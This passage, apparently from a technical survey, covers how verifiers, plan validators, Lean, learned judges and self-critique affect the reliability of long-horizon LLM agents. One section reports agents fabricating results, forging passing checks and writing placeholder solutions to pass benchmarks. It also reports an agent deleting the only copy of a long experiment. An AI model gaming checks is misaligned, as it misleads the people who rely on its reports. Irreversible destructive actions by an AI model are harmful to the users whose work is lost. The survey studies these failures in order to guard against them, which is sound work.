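| Type checker | Whether a program combines compatible kinds of data | Any well-typed program that does the wrong thing | Some programs that would run correctly |
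| Test suite | Whether a program gives the expected results on chosen inputs | Programs that fail on other inputs | Correct programs, if a test is too strict |
| Learned judge | Whatever its training or instructions tell it to look for | Some, at a rate that varies by task | Some, at a rate that varies by task |

### Generate, check, retry

In the simplest loop, the model proposes a step and the verifier accepts or rejects it. After a rejection the model proposes another, until the verifier accepts one or the tries run out. If each proposal is right with probability p, the verifier accepts with probability

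A = pβ + (1 − p)α

on each try. The loop needs 1/A tries on average, and the share of accepted steps that are right is pβ/A.

With a sound verifier, every accepted step is right, and only the number of tries depends on the model. If the model proposes a right step with probability p = 0.9 and the verifier accepts a right step with probability β = 0.95, each step takes 1.17 tries on average. With a limit of ten tries per step, a run of a million steps has about a 0.4% chance of getting stuck, and the software can detect this. A verifier can also help when the right answer isn't the most common one. If the model gets a move wrong in the same way 60% of the time, a vote usually picks the mistake, but with a sound and complete verifier the model finds the right move in 2.5 tries on average.

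A noisy verifier can lower the error rate per step, but not to zero. Suppose that 90% of proposed steps are right, and that the verifier accepts 95% of right steps and 10% of wrong ones. Of 1,000 proposals, it accepts 855 right ones and 10 wrong ones, so about 1.2% of accepted steps are wrong. The length at which half of all runs still contain no error rises from about 7 steps to about 60. But the chance of an error-free run still falls exponentially with length, and allowing more retries doesn't help, because steps accepted on a later try are wrong just as often.

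The floor is much higher on steps that are hard for the model. The table compares α = 0.1 with α = 0, with β fixed at 0.95.

| Chance that a proposal is right | Wrong share of accepted steps, noisy verifier | Average tries, noisy verifier | Average tries, sound verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 9.5% | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 10% | 49% | 5.4 | 10.5 |
| 1% | 91% | 9.2 | 105 |

On the hardest steps, the noisy loop finishes sooner mainly because it accepts wrong answers. If a step has no right answer, the loop has an 88% chance of accepting a wrong one within 20 tries.

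In these loops the model discards a rejected step and starts again. Many agents try to repair the step instead, which can damage work that was right. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) gives a condition for when this is worthwhile. Let c be the chance that the verifier flags a real error and r the chance that the agent then fixes it, while f is the chance of a false alarm on a right step and b the chance that the resulting "correction" breaks it. (These r and b are not the rates in the three-state model.) The loop helps only if

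(1 − p) × c × r > p × f × b

When 95% of steps are correct, correct steps outnumber wrong ones 19 to 1, so even infrequent false alarms matter. If the verifier catches 80% of errors and the agent fixes half of those, but the verifier also flags 10% of correct steps and the agent makes 30% of those steps wrong, accuracy falls from 95% to about 94%.

### Why more checks may not help

Checking the same answer twice should make a noisy verifier much more reliable. If the two checks err independently and the loop requires both to accept, the share of wrong answers in the first example falls from 1.2% to about 0.12%. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) proves that taking the majority result of repeated independent checks on one answer reduces the verifier's error exponentially as the number of checks grows. The theorem doesn't cover drawing new answers until one passes, because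 the verifier could mistakenly accept each new wrong answer.

Independence is as doubtful here as it was for votes. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, lets α vary from one wrong answer to another. The errors that survive the first few checks are then the ones that are best at fooling the verifier, so later checks remove fewer of them. In Han's example, half of the answers start out right, each check catches 70% of errors on average, and two checks of the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3:

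| Checks that must all accept | Wrong share if checks are independent | Wrong share with correlated checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

If the verifier never catches certain errors, running more checks can't reduce the error rate among accepted answers to zero. For example, if 90% of answers are right and 5% of the wrong ones always pass, at least 0.55% of accepted answers will be wrong.

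Extra checks can even do harm if the verifier sometimes rejects correct answers. Suppose that each check in this example accepts a correct answer 90% of the time and catches every error outside the blind spot. After one check, 0.6% of the accepted answers are wrong. After 50 checks, about half are wrong, because the checks have rejected nearly all the correct answers and kept the errors in the blind spot. Han's theory has so far been tested only on synthetic data, but it gives a good reason to try adding a different kind of check before repeating the same one.

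*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a simulation. Four verifiers with independent blind spots cut the error floor from 25% to 14% when any one of them could reject an answer. A perfect checker brought it to zero. Real verifiers may be less diverse than the simulated ones. Han cites a finding that nine judges from seven model families provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

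### Plan validators and LLM-Modulo

Researchers in automated planning had sound verifiers long before language models. They describe a task in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) by listing the possible actions, the conditions each one requires and the changes it makes. A program called VAL checks whether a plan is valid, meaning that each action's conditions hold when the agent takes it and the final state satisfies the goal.

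Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, proposed putting such a program in a loop with a language model:

1. The model writes a candidate plan.
2. A set of critics examines it. Hard critics, such as VAL, check correctness. Soft critics judge matters like style, and can be language models themselves.
3. A controller combines the complaints into a new prompt, which may say only that the plan failed or may list everything wrong with it.
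4. The loop repeats until all the hard critics accept or the rounds run out.

On its own, GPT-4 produced valid plans about 12% of the time on average. When VAL checked its plans and returned feedback, GPT-4 solved 82% of problems within 15 rounds in Blocksworld, where the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks, and 70% in a logistics domain. When the researchers disguised the names of the actions and objects in Blocksworld, it solved only about 10%, even with feedback. A verifier can guarantee that any accepted plan is valid, but the model still has to propose a valid plan, which GPT-4 rarely did with the disguised names.

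These problems came from PlanBench, a benchmark that the same research group created in 2022. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) used the benchmark to test OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, just after its release. The best earlier language model had solved 62.6% of 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, and none had reached 5% on the disguised version. o1-preview solved 97.8% of the standard problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones, but only 23.6% of 110 larger problems that needed at least 20 steps. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) combined o1 with an outside verifier, which improved performance further and guaranteed that any plan the system returned was correct.

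Language models can now plan by themselves. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave recent models 360 new tasks modeled on a 2023 planning competition, without tools, and checked every plan with the plan validator VAL.

| System | Tasks solved, normal names | Tasks solved, disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
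| Scorpion Maidu (best conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

Some valid plans were very long. GPT-5 wrote one of 1,729 steps for an elevator-control task, in which actions follow a repetitive pattern. One success isn't enough to estimate an error rate, but a plan this long would very probably have failed if the model made a fatal mistake on 1% of steps.

The argument for a verifier still holds when models plan well. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on about a third of the tasks, and a plan of several hundred steps can look plausible without being valid. VAL can check whether the plan is valid, given a correct PDDL model. Conventional planners also typically solve these tasks in seconds on one processor core, using a tiny fraction of the computation.

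Another option is to let the language model write the PDDL and leave the planning to a conventional planner. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) did this in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, using a validator's error messages to revise the PDDL. On four sets of PlanBench problems, GPT-5.4 scored 7% to 49% alone and 90% to 100% with this system. Gemini 3 Flash scored about 97% to 99% either way, leaving almost no room for improvement. The GPT-5.4 comparison needs some caution because the smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 77% alone, which suggests that the settings lowered GPT-5.4's scores. Another reason for caution is that a language model did the grading.

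A plan validator can't determine when the loop should give up, because rejecting a thousand plans doesn't show that no valid plan exists. That requires a different kind of proof. Models are also bad at recognizing unsolvable tasks. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) included ten unsolvable tasks among its 50, and the four models it tested, some of them fairly old, recognized that a task was unsolvable in under 10% of episodes.

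Their study also shows that a check has to come before the action takes effect. When systems submitted a whole plan, the best setup solved 78% of the solvable tasks. When agents acted step by step and one impossible action ended the episode, the best result was 40%. The environment detected every impossible action, but only after the agent had submitted it. The agents could have inspected the current state before acting, but they mostly didn't.

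### Machine-checked mathematics

The strongest case for outside verification is formal mathematics. Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs, and its small core program checks whether each step follows from the ones before it. Miranda points out that if a model proposes a bad step, Lean rejects it, and the system can go back and try another. The model's error rate then affects how long the search takes and whether it succeeds, but not whether an accepted proof is correct.

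Checking steps with an outside verifier has worked on hard problems. In 2025, ByteDance's Seed-Prover and Harmonic's Aristotle each produced Lean proofs for five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Lean rejects a proof with even one invalid step, but LeCun's formula doesn't apply to these systems because they can discard a bad step and continue.

Lean does not check that a theorem means what its author intended. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A translator who overlooks this can write a formal statement that differs in meaning from the original, and Lean will accept a correct proof of it. If the theorem's assumptions contradict each other, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion. Somebody still has to compare the formal statement and its definitions with the intended meaning, but this work doesn't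 grow with the length of the proof, since a reader can check a one-line theorem without reading its 10,000-line proof.

*LeanPlan* (2026) brings this approach to planning. A language model generates heuristics, which estimate how far a state is from the goal, and Lean proofs that these estimates are never too high. A search algorithm such as A* needs this property to guarantee a shortest plan. The proofs apply only to tasks that meet stated conditions, so the system has to check these conditions for each new task. In Blocksworld, for instance, at most one block can be in the robot's hand at the start, and no tower can loop back on itself.

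### Learned judges and Scout

Most agent work has no formal specification. The usual substitute is a learned judge, a model that reads a run and decides whether it is correct. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* tested six frontier models as judges on the human-labeled runs in TRAVERSE. The table shows how often they identified the exact step of the first mistake in failed runs.

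| Type of task | Average run length | Weakest judge | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 28 steps | 7.2% | 26.8% |
| Computer use | 33 steps | 22.7% | 32.3% |
| Biological data analysis | 10 steps | 36.8% | 63.2% |

The judges were often close. GPT-5.5 found the exact step in 21.9% of failed software runs, but came within three steps in 48.7%. Getting that close might be enough for an agent that can return to an earlier saved state.

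The judges did better at deciding whether a run had failed at all, though their scores overstate how well they did. The study uses F1, which combines the share of flagged runs that had failed with the share of failed runs that the judge flagged. The best scores were 69.9% for software and 88.2% for computer use, only slightly above the 67.5% and 85.7% that would come from labeling every run as failed.

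We can also estimate α and β from the published figures. On the software runs, GPT-5.5 accepted about 45% of correct runs and 18% of failed ones, while Claude Opus 4.6 accepted about 83% of correct runs and 68% of failed ones. About 49% of all the runs were correct. Keeping only those that GPT-5.5 accepted would raise that share to 71%, while keeping only those that Opus 4.6 accepted would raise it to just 54%. Both judges are far noisier than the verifier in the earlier example.

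The researchers trained Scout, a verifier with only 4 billion parameters, to find the first mistake in a run. They gave Gemini 3 Flash the human labels for 1,904 runs, had it write step-by-step explanations, and trained Scout to imitate those explanations. They then used reinforcement learning to reward Scout when its own judgments matched the labels.

The researchers rewarded Scout's step labels by multiplying its accuracy on right steps by its accuracy on wrong steps. Averaging the two would have given Scout 0.5 for labeling every step as right, even though it would have caught no mistakes. With multiplication, that strategy gets zero for its step labels on a failed run. The researchers also added a smaller reward for a correct verdict on the whole run, because otherwise Scout would have received no signal until it found its first real mistake.

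With a single attempt per task, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 81.8% on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 computer-use tasks. When Scout chose among several recorded runs for each task, success rose to 90.2%, though this gain includes the benefit of having several runs to choose from. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much larger model, reached 84.3% as the verifier on the same runs, about six points, or roughly five tasks, below Scout. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software tasks, Scout reached 78.0% and Gemini 3 Flash 77.4%, a difference of three tasks. Scout may have helped more on Terminal-Bench because most of its training runs came from terminal work.

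Scout's result suggests that training on labeled mistakes can matter more than size, but a verifier can help without special training. The candidate runs came from *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), which uses a model with no such training as the judge. It compares runs in pairs, scores them on a 20-level scale against three criteria, and repeats each evaluation eight times. A judge can also choose single actions during a run. In *Mid-Harness* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol chose among actions proposed by a 9-billion-parameter agent, which completed 64.6% of tasks with four proposals per step and 68.0% with eight.

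Extra attempts may not help if the judge is weak. *SkillTV-Bench* (2026) used 14 tasks to simulate choosing at random among the runs a judge accepted. With GPT-5.2 as the judge and ten runs to choose from, the result was slightly worse than taking a single run. Fourteen tasks are too few to show exactly when this happens, but the result is consistent with how poorly the judges in TRAVERSE discriminated.

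### Passing the check without doing the task

We have treated α as fixed so far, but it can rise when a system learns what the verifier accepts. Suppose that 1% of a model's attempts at a coding task solve it and another 2% pass the tests by returning the expected outputs for the test inputs. Reinforcement learning that rewards passing will make both kinds of attempt more common. If both grow in the same proportion until every attempt passes, the measured success rate will rise from 3% to 100%, but the real rate will rise only from 1% to 33%. If cheating is easier to learn than solving the task, the real rate will be lower.

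A generator can exploit a verifier's weaknesses without any training. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) points out that this can happen when the generator sees the verifier's earlier responses, even if the verifier is reliable on isolated answers. The detailed complaints that help in LLM-Modulo are safe when the critic is sound, but the model may also learn from a noisy critic's complaints how to get a bad plan accepted. *Valid Stopping* offers a stopping rule that keeps the expected share of wrong answers among the accepted ones below a chosen level.

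The TRAVERSE study documents a run in which an agent fabricated a result instead of computing it, and the benchmark scored the task as solved. Other agents wrote placeholder solutions, simulated a finished run or forged a passing check, most often in open-ended scientific tasks where no automatic check would expose them. Rewarding agents based on those scores would reinforce this behavior, though the study doesn't show that training caused it.

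An outcome check can also miss damage it wasn't designed to detect. In another run, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark counted that run as a success too. Across all the runs, the researchers' safety audit flagged 65 unsafe actions, three quarters of them irreversible.

One response is to give the judge better evidence than the agent's own account. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) replays a run's commands in a fresh copy of the task's environment, then lets the judge examine the result along with the record of events. This check would catch an agent that claimed to have created a file but hadn't. It could still miss invented data in a file the agent did create, unless the judge also worked out what the file should contain.

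## Asking the model to check itself

Where no program or trained judge can check a step, the model can still review its own work. In self-critique, also called intrinsic self-correction, the model reads its answer, looks for mistakes and revises, with no new information from outside. This takes only another prompt, but there is a simple argument that it shouldn't help:

1. The critic is the same model as the author, with the same knowledge and the same gaps.
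2. It sees the same information.
3. A model that judges the same information twice will usually reach the same judgment.

If all three premises hold, the critic will approve most of the author's mistakes. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) make this argument in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* by asking why a model that can correct its answer didn't give the correct answer in the first place.

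One reply is that checking an answer can be easier than producing one. Suppose the task is to color the points of a graph so that no line joins two points of the same color. With 20 points and three colors, there are about 3.5 billion possible colorings, but checking one only requires looking at each line once. The critic can also look at a finished answer, which the author didn't have while producing it.

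Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, doubt that asking a model to check its own work helps. They think language models are closer to retrieving approximate matches from their training data than to running algorithms, so the argument from complexity theory that checking is easier than solving may not apply. Checking also isn't always easier. In the Tower of Hanoi, a model can tell whether a move is legal from the top disk on each peg, but it has to work through the recursion again to notice that a subgoal names the wrong peg.

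### Early tests

Huang's team tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on school math problems (GSM8K) and multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA). Each model answered, reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. Earlier studies had reported large gains from this procedure, but they used the answer key to stop the loop as soon as the model was right.

| Model and test | First answer | After review, stopping when the key says "right" | After two rounds without the key |
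|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

The answer key can produce such gains even if the model only guesses. A CommonSenseQA question has five options, so guessing among those not yet rejected would correct, on average, half of the wrong answers in two rounds. That would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached with the key.

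Two other reported gains also disappeared under fairer comparisons. When several copies of GPT-3.5 debated their answers, they scored 83.0% on GSM8K with nine responses, but a simple majority vote over nine responses scored 88.2%. On a constrained writing task, an earlier study's review prompt had explained the task better than its original prompt. When Huang and colleagues used a better original prompt, the model scored 81.8% on its first attempt and 75.1% after self-correction.

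Stechly and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 problems from each of four planning and reasoning tasks, with up to 15 rounds per problem. In one task, the Game of 24, the model must combine four numbers into an expression equal to 24. Another, "Disguised Blocksworld", is the block-stacking task with misleading names.

| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 as its own critic | Sound verifier that says only "wrong" | Same prompt up to 15 times, sound verifier picks | Majority of 15 |
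|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 28% | 6% |
| Graph coloring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 40% | 14% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 68% | 42% |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 9% | 4% |

GPT-4 had trouble checking graph colorings, even though a short program can do it easily. It rejected 113 of 118 correct colorings and then produced worse ones.

The researchers also concluded that the content of the feedback hardly matters, because asking the same question again worked about as well, provided a sound verifier chose the answer. In their own Blocksworld tests, however, GPT-4 solved 87% of the problems when the verifier pointed out the first mistaken action, compared with 72% when it had 25 attempts at the same prompt.

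### A second try as the baseline

Accuracy before and after a review doesn't show how many answers the model fixed and how many it broke. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, separates the two. If p is the share of answers that are right at first, c the share of wrong answers that the review fixes, and γ the share of right answers that it breaks, accuracy changes by

(1 − p)c − pγ

As with false alarms from an outside verifier, changing right answers to wrong ones matters more when most answers start out right. If 95% are right at first, a review that fixed every error would still lower accuracy if it broke more than one in 19 of the right answers. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) notes that this is especially relevant to reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly.

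Nearly every step in a long plan has to be right, which leaves little room for a review to break right steps. Suppose 99% of steps are right, and a review after each step fixes half of the wrong ones but breaks 1% of the right ones. The error rate per step rises from 1% to 1.49%, and the plan length at which half of all runs are free of errors falls from 69 steps to 46.

The same accounting gives a rough test of whether a review detects errors at all. Imagine that the model ignores its first answer and tries again under the same conditions. The two attempts are then interchangeable, so on average it breaks as many answers as it fixes, however much the questions vary in difficulty. A review that fixes many more than it breaks is doing something better than this. (It might be detecting errors, or it might just be working harder the second time.)

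In the GSM8K experiment, GPT-4's first round of review reduced its right answers from 191 out of 200 to 183, a worse result than simply answering again would give on average. Only nine answers were wrong to begin with, so Reitich calculates that the review changed between 8 and 17 right answers to wrong ones. Huang's team suggest that asking for a review biases the model away from an answer that was already the best it could give.

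Models sometimes correct errors they haven't detected. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a Claude model identified only 10.1% of its errors when asked whether its answers were right, but it corrected 29.1% of them when asked to revise. Most of those corrections must have come from a new attempt at the problem. When the model was given its own guess about where the error was, it corrected only 12.8%. The most accurate of the paper's three models corrected the smallest share of its errors, but it was right 94% of the time, so that share may be based on very few errors.

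### Errors in the model's own turn

Premise 3 suggests that a model misses its mistakes because it lacks the knowledge to recognize them. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by inserting the same error either into the user's message or into the model's own unfinished response, which the model then continued. For example, when a user claimed that 1 + 1 is 3, the model objected and explained why the answer is 2, but when its own response began with "The answer is 3", it stopped there.

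Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's own text) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's text)

The blind spot is the relative drop in how often a model reaches the right answer when an error is in its own response instead of the user's message. For example, a drop from 80% to 28% is a blind spot of 65%. The average across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. The errors ranged from off-by-one slips in trivial questions to real mistakes from model-written math solutions. The models often failed to fix errors they were able to fix, which premise 3 doesn't predict.

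Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. With Qwen3-14B in non-thinking mode, accuracy rose from 12% to 87%, slightly higher than in thinking mode. But every problem in the benchmark contains an error, so Tsui measured c in the accounting above but not γ, which here is how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer.

The likely cause of the blind spot is training data. In several widely used collections of example conversations, the median response contains no correction markers, such as "wait" or "hold on". In two collections written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. When Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 of these reasoning examples, its blind spot shrank by 76%. The model got better at correcting math errors even though over 98% of the examples weren't about math, so it probably learned a general habit of correcting errors rather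 than more math.

Tsui also found a direction in the internal activity of two small models that distinguishes the user's text from the model's own. Shifting the activity toward "user" made the models correct more errors in their own responses. Adding the word "Wait" barely moved the activity along this direction, so "Wait" seems to work in some other way. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) points out that the methods known to improve self-correction don't explain why writing a token would make a model less able to detect an error in it.

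The 64.5% figure is not an estimate of how often models miss their own mistakes in ordinary use. When Tsui took errors that models had made and failed to correct, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The blind spot therefore accounts for at least that share of the uncorrected errors. The models missed the rest whether the errors were presented as their own or the user's, as we would expect if the model checking the work has the same gaps as the model that wrote it.

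Still, an agent system can easily use the finding by passing one agent's output to another as input, so that the error appears in text the second agent didn't write. Wang and colleagues counted independent judges that read the ignored evidence among the safeguards they expected would have covered most of their 95 failed runs.

### Training a model to correct itself

Models can be trained on examples of correction, but it matters whose errors the examples contain. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced SCoRe, which uses reinforcement learning to reward a model for successfully correcting its own attempts. On MATH, a set of competition problems, second attempts were 4.4 points more accurate than first attempts, which the paper describes as the first significant gain of this kind. The model fixed 14.5% of its wrong answers, compared with 9.5%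 before training. Most of the improvement came from a drop in the rate at which it changed right answers to wrong ones, from 15.8% to 1.4%. If training had only made the model revise less often, it would have fixed fewer errors, so its revisions seem to depend on whether the first answer was right.

Simple fine-tuning on pairs of wrong and right answers did not achieve this. A model trained that way repaired a fixed collection of faulty programs nearly as well as SCoRe, but it was worse at revising its own programs than it had been before the training. It had practiced on mistakes unlike its own, which is the distribution shift that on-policy training is meant to prevent.

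In *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2024) tested several strategies for planning, including one that used artificial mistakes. They took an action from later in a correct plan, inserted it too early, marked it as wrong and let the plan continue correctly. The strategies generally made plans more likely to run without an impossible action, but not more likely to reach the goal. Only reinforcement learning improved both.

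*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model trained both to write and to check mathematical proofs in ordinary language, where no program like Lean can decide whether a proof is correct. The training has four parts:

- A verifier learns to find faults in proofs.
- A second check, called meta-verification, tests whether the reported faults are real. Without it, a verifier could give a bad proof the low score it deserves while inventing the reason.
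- The proof writer earns a reward for finding and fixing faults in its own proof before it submits the final version.
- As the proofs get harder, the developers spend more computation on checking them, and use the results as new training labels for the verifier.

The first premise is weaker for a model like this, because training has taught it judgments that an ordinary proof writer wouldn't have. The paper reports strong results on competition mathematics, but we can't tell from those results alone how much the self-checking contributed, since a model trained this way should also write better first drafts.

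*Corrector Sampling in Language Models* (Gat, Shaul and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) describes a method that lets a model return to a window of recently written tokens and replace some of them. The earlier rule that a next-token model can't delete a token therefore doesn't apply. An 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for this improved by about 10% in relative terms on reasoning and coding tests, which would raise a score of 40% to 44%. The method could catch a wrong disk number in the last move, but not a wrong subgoal that had already left the window.

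### Backtracking in reasoning text

Reasoning models often write "wait" and start again unprompted, a behavior that reinforcement learning can reward. In Tsui's test, reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some were better at correcting errors in their own text than in the user's.

But much of the checking these models write down doesn't change their answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 solutions to math problems from each of eight reasoning models. They marked every point at which a solution reached a candidate answer, then compared each candidate with the next. In over 90% of cases the answer stayed the same, and the share in which a wrong answer became right was mostly below 2%. Everything after the first candidate took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

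Backtracking may still be useful. On the easier tests, most first answers were right, which left few errors to fix. Kang and colleagues also count only corrections made after the first complete answer. A correction made halfway through a derivation helps make the first answer right, so the study counts it as part of the first try. For a planner, these earlier corrections are probably more important.

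The same researchers trained two smaller models on solutions cut off after the first candidate answer or after the sixth, with the same total amount of text. Models trained on the longer solutions were about 4 points more accurate, but almost all of the gain came from better first answers, and later reflection added only 0.3 points.

Models also seem to reflect more on easy problems than on hard ones, where they are more likely to be wrong. Kang and *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) both report this pattern. *Self-Verification Dilemma* also found that 40% to 58% of reflective steps only rechecked an earlier result, while the rest reconsidered the approach.

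### Tests on newer models

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, repeated the basic experiment with newer models and got better results than Huang's team. With all models combined, self-correction improved the score on every benchmark, but the improvement depended heavily on the task. The table gives the fixed and broken answers as shares of all questions. SAT problems ask for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, BBEH is a set of difficult reasoning problems (here the multiple-choice ones), and HLE consists of expert-level exam questions.

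| Test and model | Right at first | Fixed by review | Broken by review |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 17.9% | 0% |
| SAT, Mistral Large | 34.6% | 32.5% | 2.1% |
| BBEH, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0% | 12.75% | 13.25% |
| BBEH, Gemini 3 Pro | 84.0% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| HLE, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0% | 11.0% | 8.5% |
| HLE, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2% | 10.6% | 9.3% |

On BBEH and HLE, the two right-hand columns are close together, as they would be if the models had simply tried again. Haiku ended up slightly worse on BBEH than it started. On SAT, however, the models fixed many answers and broke almost none. Like graph coloring, SAT is hard to solve but easy to check, since the model only has to substitute its values into the formula. GPT-4 rejected nearly every correct coloring in 2023, whereas Haiku broke none of its correct SAT solutions. The problems and prompts differ, but newer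 models seem able to take advantage of easier checking, at least when the rules are explicit.

The experiment doesn't compare self-correction with repeated sampling that uses the same amount of compute, so some of the SAT gain may come from the extra compute rather than the check. Extra compute is a harder way to explain a low rate of broken answers. Across the parts of BBEH, self-correction also helped more where answers were easier to verify (a rank correlation of 0.65), although the ratings of verifiability came from language models.

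On open-ended tasks, a model asked to check itself may also revise almost every answer and do worse as a result. In Codenames, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue to several target words, Haiku replaced its clue in about 99% of turns when asked to reconsider, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Stav and colleagues found this only with that model and game, and suggest that such a high revision rate is a warning sign in itself.

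### What the second pass contributes

Researchers can test whether a reviewer uses a draft at all by replacing the draft with an empty one. Ning, Li and Yu (2026) did this in *Revision or Re-Solving?*, with one model reviewing another's work. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o-mini got 33.3% right, which rose to 87.4% after Gemini Flash reviewed its answers. Gemini Flash scored slightly higher without the draft, getting 89.9% when it saw only the question and 90.4% when it "reviewed" a meaningless placeholder. In programming, the reviewer did significantly worse with a weak model's draft than with an empty stub, apparently because it kept parts of the draft's bad structure.

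These experiments used two different models, so they don't measure self-critique directly. The placeholder would be just as useful as a control when a model reviews its own work. A gain over the placeholder would be much better evidence of error correction than a rise in accuracy alone.

Another control tests how well a model corrects its errors when it doesn't have to find them. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), the software told the model whether its first answer was right, without revealing the correct one. Compared with ordinary self-reflection, this raised accuracy by only 1.1 points for DeepSeek-R1 and by 7.4 for GPT-4o, the smallest and largest gains among five models. The questions had four options, so a model that ruled out its first answer and guessed among the other three would fix a third of its errors on average. Fixing more than that would suggest the model had used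 what it knew about the problem.

A model can also be unable to correct an error after it has been flagged. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) makes this point about obscure chemical facts. If a checker flags a claim but supplies no reference value, the model can repair the claim only by getting the fact right on another try. The chance of that is close to zero if the model never learned the fact, however reliable the checker is.

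## Searching over alternatives and going back

If the model's first attempt at a step or plan is wrong, the system can try others. "Search" can refer to three ways of doing this. In best-of-N selection, the model writes N complete attempts and an evaluator picks one. In tree search, the software keeps several partial plans and repeatedly extends the most promising one. In backtracking, a system that has hit a dead end returns to an earlier state and tries a different next step.

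Searching for a long plan can take far fewer steps if the evaluator can judge unfinished work. Suppose each step has a 99% chance of being right and a sound verifier can judge only finished plans. A 100-step plan is right 37% of the time, so the model needs 2.7 attempts on average. A 1,000-step plan is right about once in 23,000 attempts, so the model would have to write about 23 million steps on average. If the verifier could judge each step as it was written, the same plan would take about 1,010 steps.

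### A tree search on two disks

Consider the Tower of Hanoi with two disks on peg A that have to go to peg C. The shortest solution moves disk 1 to B, disk 2 to C, and disk 1 to C. A simple tree search works like this:

1. The software takes the partial plan with the highest score from its memory, or the oldest one if there is a tie.
2. The model proposes the possible next moves.
3. The evaluator scores the position after each move. Here the score is the share of disks on peg C.
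4. The software saves the extended plans with their scores, leaving out positions it has already seen, and repeats the process until a plan reaches the goal.

| Round | Plan the search extends | New moves and their scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (start) | disk 1 to B: 0; disk 1 to C: 0.5 |
| 2 | disk 1 to C | disk 2 to B: 0.5 |
| 3 | disk 1 to C, disk 2 to B | disk 1 to A: 0; disk 1 to B: 0 |
| 4 | disk 1 to B | disk 2 to C: 0.5 |
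| 5 | disk 1 to B, disk 2 to C | disk 1 to A: 0.5; disk 1 to C: 1 (solved) |

The evaluator gives the wrong first move a higher score because that move puts a disk on C. The search follows that branch until its continuations score zero, then returns to the right first move, which it has kept in memory since round 1. An evaluator that counted the remaining moves would have led to the solution in three rounds.

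*When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) tested a version that adds a simulation before the scoring. The model completes each partial plan, the evaluator scores the finished plans, and the new step gets the best of those scores. If the model had followed "disk 1 to B" with the two correct moves, that step would have scored 1 in the first round, and the search would have avoided the detour. But with this method, the model has to write many complete plans to choose a single step.

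### How accurate the evaluator must be

On steps that the model gets right only 1% of the time, about nine in ten of the candidates that the noisy verifier from the earlier example accepts are wrong. Generating more candidates makes it more likely that at least one is right, but it doesn't help the verifier identify which one.

When the system keeps the candidate with the highest score, generating more candidates can make the result worse. Suppose 30% of candidates are right and score 0.9, 69% are wrong and score 0.5, and 1% are wrong but get a perfect score. The system then succeeds only if it draws at least one right candidate and no wrong candidate with a perfect score. It succeeds 30% of the time with one candidate and 88% with ten, but only 37% with a hundred.

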